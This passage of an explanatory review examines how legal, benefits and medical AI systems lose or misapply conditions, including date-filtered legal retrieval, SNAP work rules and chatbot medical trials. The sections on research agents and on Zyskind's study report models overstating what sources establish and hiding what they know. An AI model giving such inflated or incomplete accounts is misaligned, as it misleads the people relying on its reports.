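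A language model drafted 697 questions, and a lawyer and two senior law students rejected more than half of them. Some of the remaining questions depend on amendments made after the models' training data ended, and the others on older law. The team's retrieval system extracts the date from the question and applies a hard filter, which excludes every version of the law not in force on that date, however similar its wording. It then searches the remaining versions. The table gives the share of answers whose legal conclusion earned full marks, for questions that depend on a single provision.

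| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Date filter, then similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendments, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Recent amendments, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| Older law, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| Older law, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% |

Prior and colleagues chose questions on which the old and new law disagree, but did not discard those that models could already answer. Many have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could get a moderate score by guessing. But the prompt told models to decline when they lacked information, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 older-law questions when it had no documents. Some of its apparent improvement with documents therefore comes from answering more often.

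Even with the right version, these scores are well below the French ones, probably because the German questions require legal reasoning and not just a number. No model's reasoning earned full marks on more than 53% of the questions in any set. When the team removed the date filter for a subset of questions, accuracy fell substantially, which is evidence that the filter accounted for much of the accuracy.

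A language model marked the answers, a practice Cymbler and colleagues avoided. But it had a reference answer to compare with, and its marks correlated strongly (0.85) with those a legal expert gave to 192 of the answers.

Web search did not reliably fix the problem. With it, models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other methods showed no significant gap. Prior and colleagues suspect that search engines favour fresh pages and so return current law. The models may also search badly. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* that AI agents researching Chinese law rarely put a date in their queries.

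### Which date counts

A date filter works only if it uses the right date, which may be neither today's date nor the latest one in the question. A court deciding whether a doctor was negligent has to judge the treatment by the medical knowledge available when it was given. Ishihara and colleagues point out that a system that always used the newest sources would hold the doctor to knowledge that nobody had yet.

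De Martim notes that laws can enter into force on one date and apply from another, which complicates the choice further. The American tax authority publishes documents called Revenue Procedures in the autumn for the following year, so for a question about December 2017, the most recent document would contain the figures for 2018. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) found that taking the latest document before a date selected the wrong year. Checking which tax years each document covered, and using the later document if an earlier one had been replaced, gave the right document in all eleven cases.

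The same work looked at how firms are classed as small or medium-sized under Korean law. A search limited to the statute in force on the relevant date found only 16% of the provisions needed. The classification can also depend on transitional provisions in the addenda to Korean statutes, which may keep an old rule in force for firms it already covered. The latest text of the main article may therefore apply to some firms but not others.

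Someone also has to compile the old versions of laws. France publishes them with their dates, but Germany has no official machine-readable database of past versions, so Prior and colleagues relied on a private website. It is risky to have a language model reconstruct old versions from amending laws. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models produced the exact text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

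### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers were already paying for tools with this weakness in 2024. That spring, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested three of them, one from LexisNexis and two from Thomson Reuters, for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). Of the 202 questions they used, seventy depended on jurisdiction or time. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong.

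The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. They used "support" as lawyers do, so the source had to be governing law. An answer that accurately restated a case from the wrong jurisdiction would get a high faithfulness score but fail this test. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

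Some hallucinated answers relied on "inapplicable authority", meaning a real document that came from the wrong jurisdiction or court, concerned the wrong statute, or had since been overruled. For example, Lexis+ AI answered a question about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in the tax court. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw. Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates suggests that it affected roughly 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool. The estimate is rough because one answer could have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them without seeing inside the systems.

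Those figures describe products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test. Independent measurements since then are scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found only a few evaluations of legal AI, each covering particular tools and tasks at one point in time. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) has recorded 2,203 court cases in which AI hallucinations came up, 1,264 of them from 2026. But that count rises as more people use the tools, and it includes citations to invented cases, so it doesn't measure how often a real source fails to apply.

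The closest follow-up, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested newer Westlaw and Lexis features for comparing the laws of the fifty states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw scored 58% and Lexis 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped develop, scored 83%. Its score rose to 92% after the team corrected omissions in the government survey used as the answer key. They did not make the same correction throughout for the commercial tools, so those tools' true scores may be somewhat higher. The task differs from the 2024 one, so comparing the results can't show whether the products have improved.

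Using only the latest version of the law would not prevent some of STARA's remaining errors. For Michigan, it reported a method of calculating weekly benefits that covers only benefit years beginning before October 2000. For Indiana, it reported one for claims filed before July 2012. No new claimant can use either rule, but both are still printed in the current code. These errors are partly the fault of the test, because the questions did not specify whether expired rules counted, but someone who had just lost a job would clearly need the current rule. In two other cases, STARA cited the law of the wrong state.

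### A benefits question with several right answers

The American food benefit SNAP shows how date, place and class of person can combine. Suppose a 62-year-old woman who has no children and is out of work but able to work asks whether SNAP has a work requirement for someone her age. According to a page from USDA, the US Department of Agriculture, people aged 16 to 59 who can work will probably have to meet the "general work requirements". A system could retrieve that passage and correctly tell her that she is too old for them.

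But SNAP has a second set of work rules, which apply at different ages. They limit adults who do not work, train or volunteer at least 80 hours a month to three months of benefits in three years. A law passed in July 2025 changed who is exempt from this time limit, according to USDA guidance. Fox Business' *New SNAP work requirements take effect in more states under Trump-backed law* compares the old and new groups. The table applies both sets of rules to five people who can work but do not, assuming no other exemption or local waiver covers them.

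| Person | Before the 2025 law | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 62, no children | Exempt | Time limit applies |
| Aged 40, with one child aged 15 | Exempt | Time limit applies |
| Aged 40, with one child aged 10 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Aged 30, a veteran, no children | Exempt | Time limit applies |
| Aged 30, not a veteran, no children | Time limit applies | Time limit applies |

The woman who asked is in the first row. If she relies on the passage about people aged 16 to 59, she could lose her benefits after three months.

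The time limit also depended on where a person lived. According to Ballotpedia's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program work requirements*, in mid-2025 three states had statewide waivers of the limit, and 25 had waivers for particular counties with high unemployment. So the 30-year-old in the last row could have been free of the limit in one county and subject to it in the next. By February 2026, USDA listed no active waivers. The new law also created special exemptions for Alaska and Hawaii, and states began to enforce the new rules at different times.

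USDA has warned that its materials on the time limit from before 4 July 2025 may be out of date. A retrieval system can act on that warning if it records each document's publication date, and it can also record which state or county a waiver covers. The exemption for parents is harder to handle with such labels, because one current, nationwide document contains the right rule for both 40-year-olds in the table. To answer both correctly, the system has to keep "under 14" attached to the exemption and compare that limit with the age of each person's child.

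## Conditions lost or misapplied between source and answer

A RAG system can lose a condition such as SNAP's "under 14" when it splits the document into passages, or when the model shortens and combines those passages. Even if the condition reaches the model, the model may apply it to the wrong parent.

### Splitting a document

Suppose a guideline on heart failure contains two sentences under separate headings:

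- Treatment: "Offer spironolactone to patients with severe heart failure."
- Cautions: "Do not start spironolactone if potassium is above 5.0 mEq/L."

When a retrieval system splits a guideline into passages, it may respond to a doctor's question about treating severe heart failure by retrieving only the treatment passage, without the potassium limit given elsewhere. The model then answers "Offer spironolactone to patients with severe heart failure" and links to the guideline. The passage fully supports this answer, but a patient with a potassium level of 5.6 mmol/L should not start the drug.

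*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a test of Google's Gemini models. The patient had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, with a draining fistula near the anus. When given only the reference text's section on investigations, the model ordered every scan the patient needed but left out the antibiotics, which appear in the section on treatment. It included them when given the whole text. An exclusion can also be lost when a text is split this way.

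In a web search, the search tool splits pages into snippets. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied AI agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. GPT-5.6 Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 90 words. It opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%.

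### Summarising a study

A trial report may state that a drug "reduced heart attacks in these participants". If a summary shortens this to the drug "reduces heart attacks", it leaves out the participants. The shortened version is what linguists call a generic, a statement about a whole category without "some", "most" or a number.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models broaden claims in this way. They collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. The ten models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. A summary counted as broader than its source if it used a generic claim, the present tense or a recommendation where the source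 did not. The table paraphrases three examples.

| Original abstract | Model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, blood clots within 90 days were more common with aspirin than with enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations. (Llama 3.3 70B) | The reason for the operation and the 90 days are gone. |
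| Two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is effective and safe for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. (Llama 3.3 70B) | The doses, the comparison and the 26 weeks are gone, and "safe" is new. |
| Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. | For these women, each additional healthy choice lowers the risk. (ChatGPT-4o) | The group is intact, but an association has become a cause. |

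Someone who needs a hip replacement after a fracture could reasonably think the enoxaparin summary applies to them, although all the patients in the trial had osteoarthritis.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad claim. When asked only for a summary, DeepSeek made a broad claim in 46 cases, ChatGPT-4o in 65 and Llama 3.3 70B in 89. The study's main finding is that these three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, which is the increase over the original 20 across the different prompts. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the abstracts.

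The researchers also compared several of the models with experts who summarised the same full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' odds of including a broad claim were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70), but this does not mean that broad claims were five times as common. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries contained one, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The models' odds would then be 4.85 times that, or 3.23, which corresponds to 76% of their summaries.

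When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad claim nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek broadened 67 of the 100 medical abstracts, up from 29, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened only 8, down from 14. Peters and Chin-Yee can only speculate about the reason. Setting the randomness of the models' output to its minimum lowered the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

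These figures don't measure how often summaries drop a condition. The summary about diabetes in pregnancy counts as an overgeneralisation even though it names the right women, while a summary that dropped "for osteoarthritis" but stayed in the past tense might not count. The researchers also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true.

### How readers interpret the shorter claim

A missing condition does less harm if readers supply it themselves. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence findings, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", on a five-point scale from applying "only to the people studied" to applying to "all people". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1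 answered the same questions.

Biomedical researchers rated generic findings 0.48 points narrower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them 0.32 points narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader. A researcher who writes that statins reduce heart attacks may therefore expect readers to add limits that a lay reader doesn't add. A model that summarises the paper is even less likely to add them.

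Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred wording that began with "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's.

The differences in ratings are modest, and participants saw each sentence without the surrounding article. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have rated how broad the sentence sounded instead of how widely they believed the finding applied.

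### Merging passages

A model that receives several passages usually has to combine them, and they may be meant for different people. Suppose a passport office's website contains two passages:

- First passport: "Book an interview and bring your birth certificate."
- Renewal: "Send us your old passport. You do not need an interview."

Someone asks how to get a passport, and the model replies, "Send us your old passport, then book an interview and bring your birth certificate." A first-time applicant has no old passport to send, and someone renewing has no interview to attend, so neither can follow the whole procedure. Boyd's patient, by contrast, met the condition for each of the five guidelines.

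The faithfulness score may not reflect this, because claims are checked one at a time. "Send us your old passport" comes from one passage and "book an interview" from the other, so both count as supported, although neither passage supports the sequence.

Singha Roy and colleagues found the same fault in real reports and call it unsupported composition. One report discussed three techniques for making large AI models more efficient and concluded that together they would prevent any sharp increase in response times. The cited papers showed that each technique can save computation in particular settings. None of the papers tested all three together, and each technique can add delays.

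### Research agents in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the 2025 summarising experiment on the latest models, but work by Singha Roy and colleagues comes close. They define a smoothed claim as a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. To find such claims, one AI agent collects evidence from the documents for each conclusion, and another looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means it is materially misleading.

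On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 29% from GPT-5.6 Luna, just over half from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had stayed closest to their sources in the 2025 experiment, but we can't tell from these two results whether Claude models have become worse, because summarising one abstract is too different from drawing conclusions from dozens of web pages.

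The true rates may be lower than these, because a human annotator who checked 73 claims agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. The next table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more on 61 of the questions. Its comparison between conditions is probably more reliable, because the same judge scored every condition.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
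| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions to calibrate its claims | 26% | 44% |
| Full text of the documents it had cited | 23% | 51% |
| Full text, with the same instructions | 12% | 25% |

Agents therefore leave out their sources' limits partly because they don't read them. But even when they had the full text, they often left the limits out until the prompt asked for calibrated claims. The simple 2025 warning against inaccuracies had not helped.

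*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found a similar gap between what models can judge and what they write. Given 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models also overstated what related papers had established, though they recognised most of these overstatements when separately asked to check the full texts. Among 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their answers.

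Summaries of a single document may be less of a problem. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of a consensus statement on rehabilitation after injuries to the meniscus (knee cartilage). But the study was small, and its authors warn that the lack of a significant difference does not show that the models matched the experts.

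### When the model has the guideline and the patient's details

As the Android example showed, a model can also receive a condition and ignore it. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities and scored their answers against criteria drawn from doctors' replies. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. Between 35% and 48% involved neglecting details such as the patient's history or test results, and 22% to 32% involved applying a guideline too rigidly.

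The abstract describes the first range as a share of failures, but the range covers only each model's worst answers. For GPT-5.2, those answers were 35 cases, or 1.3% of the whole test, and nobody classified the other 2,656. The categories also add up to 123% for one model and 133% for another, possibly because some cases had several causes. The top figure in each range comes from these two models.

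In the main test, the models had the patient's details but no guideline, so any guideline they applied too rigidly came from their training. A smaller test on cases from January 2026 added retrieved documents. Qwen3-14B, a weak model, improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, while GPT-5.2 went only from 36.8% to 37.2%. GPT-5.2's small gain fits the researchers' view that leading models have the medical facts but don't adapt them to the patient, though the retrieved documents may not have been very useful.

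Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied both the patient's details and guidance from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors with a separate text, or monograph, for each condition. They used Gemini models to turn the American edition into 3,200 patient cases. An answer passed if it followed the monograph or gave an acceptable alternative. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 83.1% of the time with no guidance, 92.4% with the right monograph and 96.2% with only the relevant section of it. The table shows the remaining failures by type, as a percentage of all answers.

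| Error | With the relevant section | With the full monograph |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a main treatment or test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Postponed something urgent or underestimated the urgency | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| Misapplied a subgroup criterion, cutoff or contraindication | 0.82% | 1.99% |
| Left out a secondary check | 0.96% | 2.55% |
| **All failures** | 3.83% | 7.61% |

One of the misapplied criteria concerned suspected Lyme disease with joint pain lasting more than four weeks. At that stage, the monograph restricts the confirmatory blood test to one type of antibody, IgG. The model followed this rule when it was given only the relevant section, but it also ordered the test for IgM when it was given the full monograph.

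The 0.82% and 1.99% probably underestimate how often conditions were misapplied, because Gemini sorted the errors without a clinician's review and some similar ones ended up in other rows. For example, one patient had back pain with weakness in the foot, which calls for an immediate MRI scan. With the full monograph, the model usually postponed the scan because it applied a rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. This error is a misapplied condition, but it counts as a postponement. The rates of misapplied conditions can be no higher than the totals in the last row, which are about 4% with the relevant section and 8% with the full monograph.

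The comparison also shows a drawback of supplying the full monograph to avoid splitting. The full text keeps the exclusions, but it adds rules for other kinds of patient, and the model sometimes follows one of those. The test may exaggerate the advantage of the shorter text, since the researchers built each case from the section that the model then received, whereas a real system has to find that section first.

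The seven Gemini models had more trouble with conditions in cases built around differences between the American and international editions. One such case describes a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The American monograph recommends a statin for anyone with diabetes aged 40 to 75, while the international one, following British guidance, routinely offers a statin only when the risk is at least 10%. Even with the correct full monograph, the models averaged 82.4% on the American versions of these cases and 77.0% on the international ones, compared with about 87% on the ordinary cases. They did worse with the other region's monograph than with no monograph at all.

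Gemini models wrote the cases, answered them and graded the answers, which could bias the results in their favour, although the grader agreed exactly with physicians on 89% of 200 answers. Model size and age made a large difference. Given the full monograph, the older and smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite failed 22% of the ordinary cases.

These results suggest that current models can apply most written conditions when they have the right passage and a full description of the patient. Conditions are more likely to be lost or misapplied when a model works from snippets, or condenses many sources into a conclusion without being told to preserve their limits. Even a 1% error rate would affect 2.7 million of OpenEvidence's 270 million questions. The patient descriptions in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study included a medical history, examination findings and test results, but someone typing a question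 into a chatbot may supply none of these.

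## Facts about the user that the question leaves out

People who ask a chatbot a question decide what to mention, usually without having seen the document that the answer depends on. The chatbot may therefore find the right document but lack the information needed to determine whether they meet the document's conditions.

### Underspecified and ambiguous questions

The question "Does the SNAP time limit apply to me?" is clear but underspecified, meaning that it leaves out a fact needed to choose among several answers. The answer is different for a parent whose only child is 10 and for one whose only child is 15. An ambiguous question, such as "Who is the richest club in the championship?", instead has several readings, because several leagues could be "the championship". *LHAW* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out long tasks, makes much the same distinction between requests that lack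 information the task requires and requests that have several readings, each with its own complete answer.

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) treats ambiguity as one type of underspecification, but separating the two is useful here because the remedies differ. Someone who asks an ambiguous question knows what they meant and can say so. If the question is underspecified, they have to supply a fact about their circumstances, and they may not know the fact or realise that it matters.

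*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as underspecified if more than one answer remains possible given everything the system knows. It measures how much is missing by *k*, the smallest number of further facts that will settle the answer whatever those facts turn out to be. A particular person may need to supply fewer than *k* facts. A parent living with a ten-year-old is exempt from SNAP's time limit whatever the parent's age, so that single fact is enough, but someone without children also has to give their age and perhaps much else. An adviser can't tell in advance which of them is asking, and this is one reason official forms are so long.

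A correct answer does not prove that the system had enough information. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, an earlier test in which models have to ask for missing clinical details, a fairly small model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone. Those correct answers were partly luck, as with the man who got the right ibuprofen dose.

### Why people leave out what matters

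A person needs to know a rule's conditions to know which facts to give, but those conditions are part of what she is asking about. Someone who knew that the SNAP exemption ends when a child turns 14 would mention her child's age, but she would also have little need to ask.

Training in a subject seems to help people include the relevant facts when they ask about it. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student read the facts and claims of a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the plaintiff, and asked whether the court would support the claims. Experts had marked the details on which each dispute depended. The law students included 86.6% of these details. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were only about a tenth shorter.

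A real plaintiff would remember the case far better than someone who had read it for two minutes, so the percentages mean little. The difference between the groups is more informative and suggests that people without legal training find it hard to judge which facts a court will care about, though even the law students left out more than one key detail in eight.

Models do not reliably flag these omissions. The three that Zhang and colleagues tested on incomplete consultations alerted the user to missing information in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In a medical conversation from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the researchers withheld the second half of the user's last message, and one model still produced a detailed plan for postnatal depression without a warning that important information might be missing.

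### The Oxford-led study of chatbots and the public

The largest study of members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions found that omissions were only part of the problem. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial, which involved 1,298 people in Britain. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache that develops after a night out. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines.

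The table combines figures from Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), the publisher's press release, and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. The first row covers tests in which the researchers gave the models the full scenario directly, without a participant.

| Who made the decision | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
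| Participants using a model | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| Participants using their usual resources | 47% | about 43% |

The details participants left out can explain only part of the fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. According to heise online, the models named at least one correct condition in 65 to 73% of the conversations, so incomplete descriptions can explain a loss of at most 22 to 30 points. The remaining loss of at least 30 points occurred when participants failed to adopt a correct suggestion. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that the models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions and participants kept 1.33, of which about a third were right. People who don't know which of their symptoms matter may also be unable to tell which suggestion fits them.

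The omissions still led to wrong answers. In one conversation, a participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from participants who entered too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. This share is probably rough, since the researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand.

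Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One called it a "terrible headache" and was advised to rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help at once. The difference was more than wording, because a sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed and only the second participant mentioned it. The omission only partly excuses GPT-4o's advice to the first participant, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis and should have prompted concern anyway.

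Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the 94.9% figure was somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. That is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of how well models do "alone". It also helps explain the result, because a doctor writing a scenario includes the facts a doctor considers relevant. Even with those facts, the models recommended the wrong action in over 40% of cases.

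The researchers ran the study in late 2024 with then state-of-the-art models, and participants described invented symptoms rather than their own. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the one in the study. The trial also did not compare answers with and without retrieval, although Cohere designed Command R+ for use with retrieval. A RAG system would face the same difficulty, because its search starts from the same incomplete message. If the message describes only stomach pain, the search could reasonably return a passage on indigestion.

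### Liver tests in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries of web pages, written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that Google had removed them for two searches about the normal range for liver blood tests and liver function tests. According to Gizmodo's *Google pulls some health related AI Overviews*, the newspaper had found lists of numbers with "no accounting for nationality, sex, ethnicity or age of patients". Someone with liver disease could see a result inside the range, conclude that they are healthy and put off further tests.

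Google would not discuss individual removals. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that the company confirmed it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies. The article also reports that slightly reworded searches could still produce these summaries. Google also said it makes "broad improvements", according to Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice*.

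The same investigation found a different kind of error. aggregoctt's *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, describes a summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Standard guidance is the opposite, because these patients need to keep their weight up, so the advice was wrong for the people it addressed. A normal range for a liver test can be accurate for the group it came from and still mislead someone of another age or sex. The press often called both misinformation, but correcting the text would fix only the diet advice. According to the same report, Google disabled only the summaries about liver tests.

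Missing facts about the user only partly explain the liver case. Someone who searches for "the normal range" has not asked about themselves, and a good page could give separate ranges for men and women. If the pages behind the summary gave separate ranges, the model omitted a distinction that its sources made. If they gave a single range, the summary needed both a better source and some facts about the searcher.

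The incident led to some changes. At the end of January, the British Liver Trust (2026), a charity now called Liver UK, announced that Google had changed how its summaries presented liver results after pressure from several health organisations. In November, Liver UK (2026) joined an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information, including the use of trusted UK sources and proper monitoring of the effects on patients. Trusted sources would probably have prevented the advice about fat, but a search engine using them still wouldn't know the searcher's age.

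### Questions that no document can answer

Some questions depend on facts that are true only for a few minutes. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) studied 73 patients, average age 72, who were having skin cancer removed. While waiting for surgeons to close their wounds, the patients practised home wound care on a mock wound on the face, following 14 steps from cleaning the counter to taping down a dressing.

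Each patient wore a smartwatch and talked to a voice assistant, which read out the steps and answered questions. A medically trained researcher secretly operated the assistant, so the questions reflect what patients wanted to know rather than what a particular AI could handle.

Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions and resolved 11 of them themselves. Of the 160 that needed a response, 67 (41.9%) depended on information that was in neither the current instruction nor the full procedure. To answer 45 of these, the assistant would have had to see the result of an action, such as whether a piece of dressing was the right size. Twenty-one depended on the patient's surroundings ("Is this the tape?") and five on what the patient had already done. A few questions fell into more than one group.

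The researchers then gave seven language models the same questions, along with the conversation up to that point. They added medical information in two stages and counted the responses with at least one error.

| What the models received | Average share of responses with an error |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 68% |
| The conversation and all 14 steps | 63% |
| The conversation, all 14 steps and a four-page clinical handout | 55% |

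The last row shows roughly how a RAG system would perform if its search never missed anything relevant. Even with all this material, including the handout on care after the operation, which clinicians had checked, the best model made an error in 39% of its responses.

Most of these errors did not come from missing facts about the patient. With the handout, incorrect medical or procedural advice was still the most common fault for six of the seven models. About a third of the errors came from models treating something unseen as established or moving on too early. Since 55% of responses contained an error, that third is about 18% of all responses, which is a better estimate than 55% of how often the models made errors about the patient's situation. The 18% is approximate because GPT-4o sorted the errors into types, and the human check covered only whether a response contained an error.

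In a typical failure of this kind, from a later run with newer models, a patient asked, "This is Vaseline, right?" Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it appeared to be, although it could not see the packet. Two researchers, who couldn't see the packet either, wrote the reference answer from the same text. They answered that the Vaseline is in a labelled packet, which gave the patient a way to check.

Adding the 14 steps also caused some errors. In 35 responses, a model that had previously kept to the current step introduced a later one too soon, while only seven responses improved in this respect. The pattern appeared in six of the seven models. For example, one patient who was still washing their hands asked, "Do I do it?" Without the procedure, the model answered only about washing, but with it, the model went on to the next step. The list gave the next step but not whether the patient had finished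 the current one.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size is modest. The seven models answered 171 questions each, and the net increase of 28 premature responses is about 2% of the 1,197 total. The definition of "premature" is also strict. It included a response that began the extra instruction with "Once your hands are clean", which states the condition correctly. Bali and colleagues have a reason to count it, since a patient in the middle of an unfamiliar task then has to remember an instruction for later. But this is much less serious than telling someone to move on.

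All seven models are old, but the researchers repeated the test with six models, three of them newer, and explicitly told them not to assume anything they couldn't see and not to move on early. The average error rate across the three sets of materials was 47.5%, and the lowest for any model was 28.1%. The strongest of the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, are not close to today's best, so current systems may well do better. Better models can learn to indicate that they can't see the tape, but they still need a camera or the patient's help to identify it.

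### Giving the system records or sensors

If users can't be relied on to supply the facts, the system could get them from other sources, such as medical records. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (2026) cites a national poll in which some adults who used chatbots for health questions had uploaded test results or clinicians' notes. A system connected to a patient's health record could find her age, kidney function and prescriptions even if she didn't know they mattered.

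Sensors can supply facts that no record contains. Some of the wound-care researchers had earlier built an assistant that used a smartwatch's sound and motion data to estimate which step of a task the wearer had reached. Such an estimate could keep an assistant from giving some instructions too early, and a camera could identify the tape. But sensors are sometimes wrong too, and a system that wrongly records that a patient has washed her hands may give worse advice than one that records the step as unknown.

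Both remedies reduce the user's privacy. A microphone that detects running water also picks up every conversation in the room. A health record contains years of information, though one piece of advice may depend on only two or three facts. A system could limit the exposure by first finding the conditions on the advice, then requesting only the facts they mention. To check whether ibuprofen is safe for the woman, for instance, it needs her pregnancy status but not a record of a past visit to a psychiatrist.

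Records also have gaps that are easy to misread. If a record doesn't mention pregnancy, the patient may not be pregnant, or she may be pregnant and not have told her doctor yet. In the earlier notation, C(*u*) is still undetermined, but a program that reads every missing entry as "no" will treat the advice as applicable. Medicines bought without a prescription often go unrecorded. Even facts that doctors should write down can be missing. For example, many spironolactone patients' records didn't include the severity of their heart failure.

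A model that has the patient's record may still use it badly. In *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) use the term "contextual errors" for outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are flawed because the model lacks or misunderstands some of the context. The term covers more than missing facts about the user. A model that learned from one hospital's patients may do badly at another, and a model trained on textbooks and exam questions may not handle a patient with several diseases. Li and colleagues propose models that can adjust to such differences while in use, for example by relying on laboratory results and notes when a tumour image is unavailable, but they did not test such a system.

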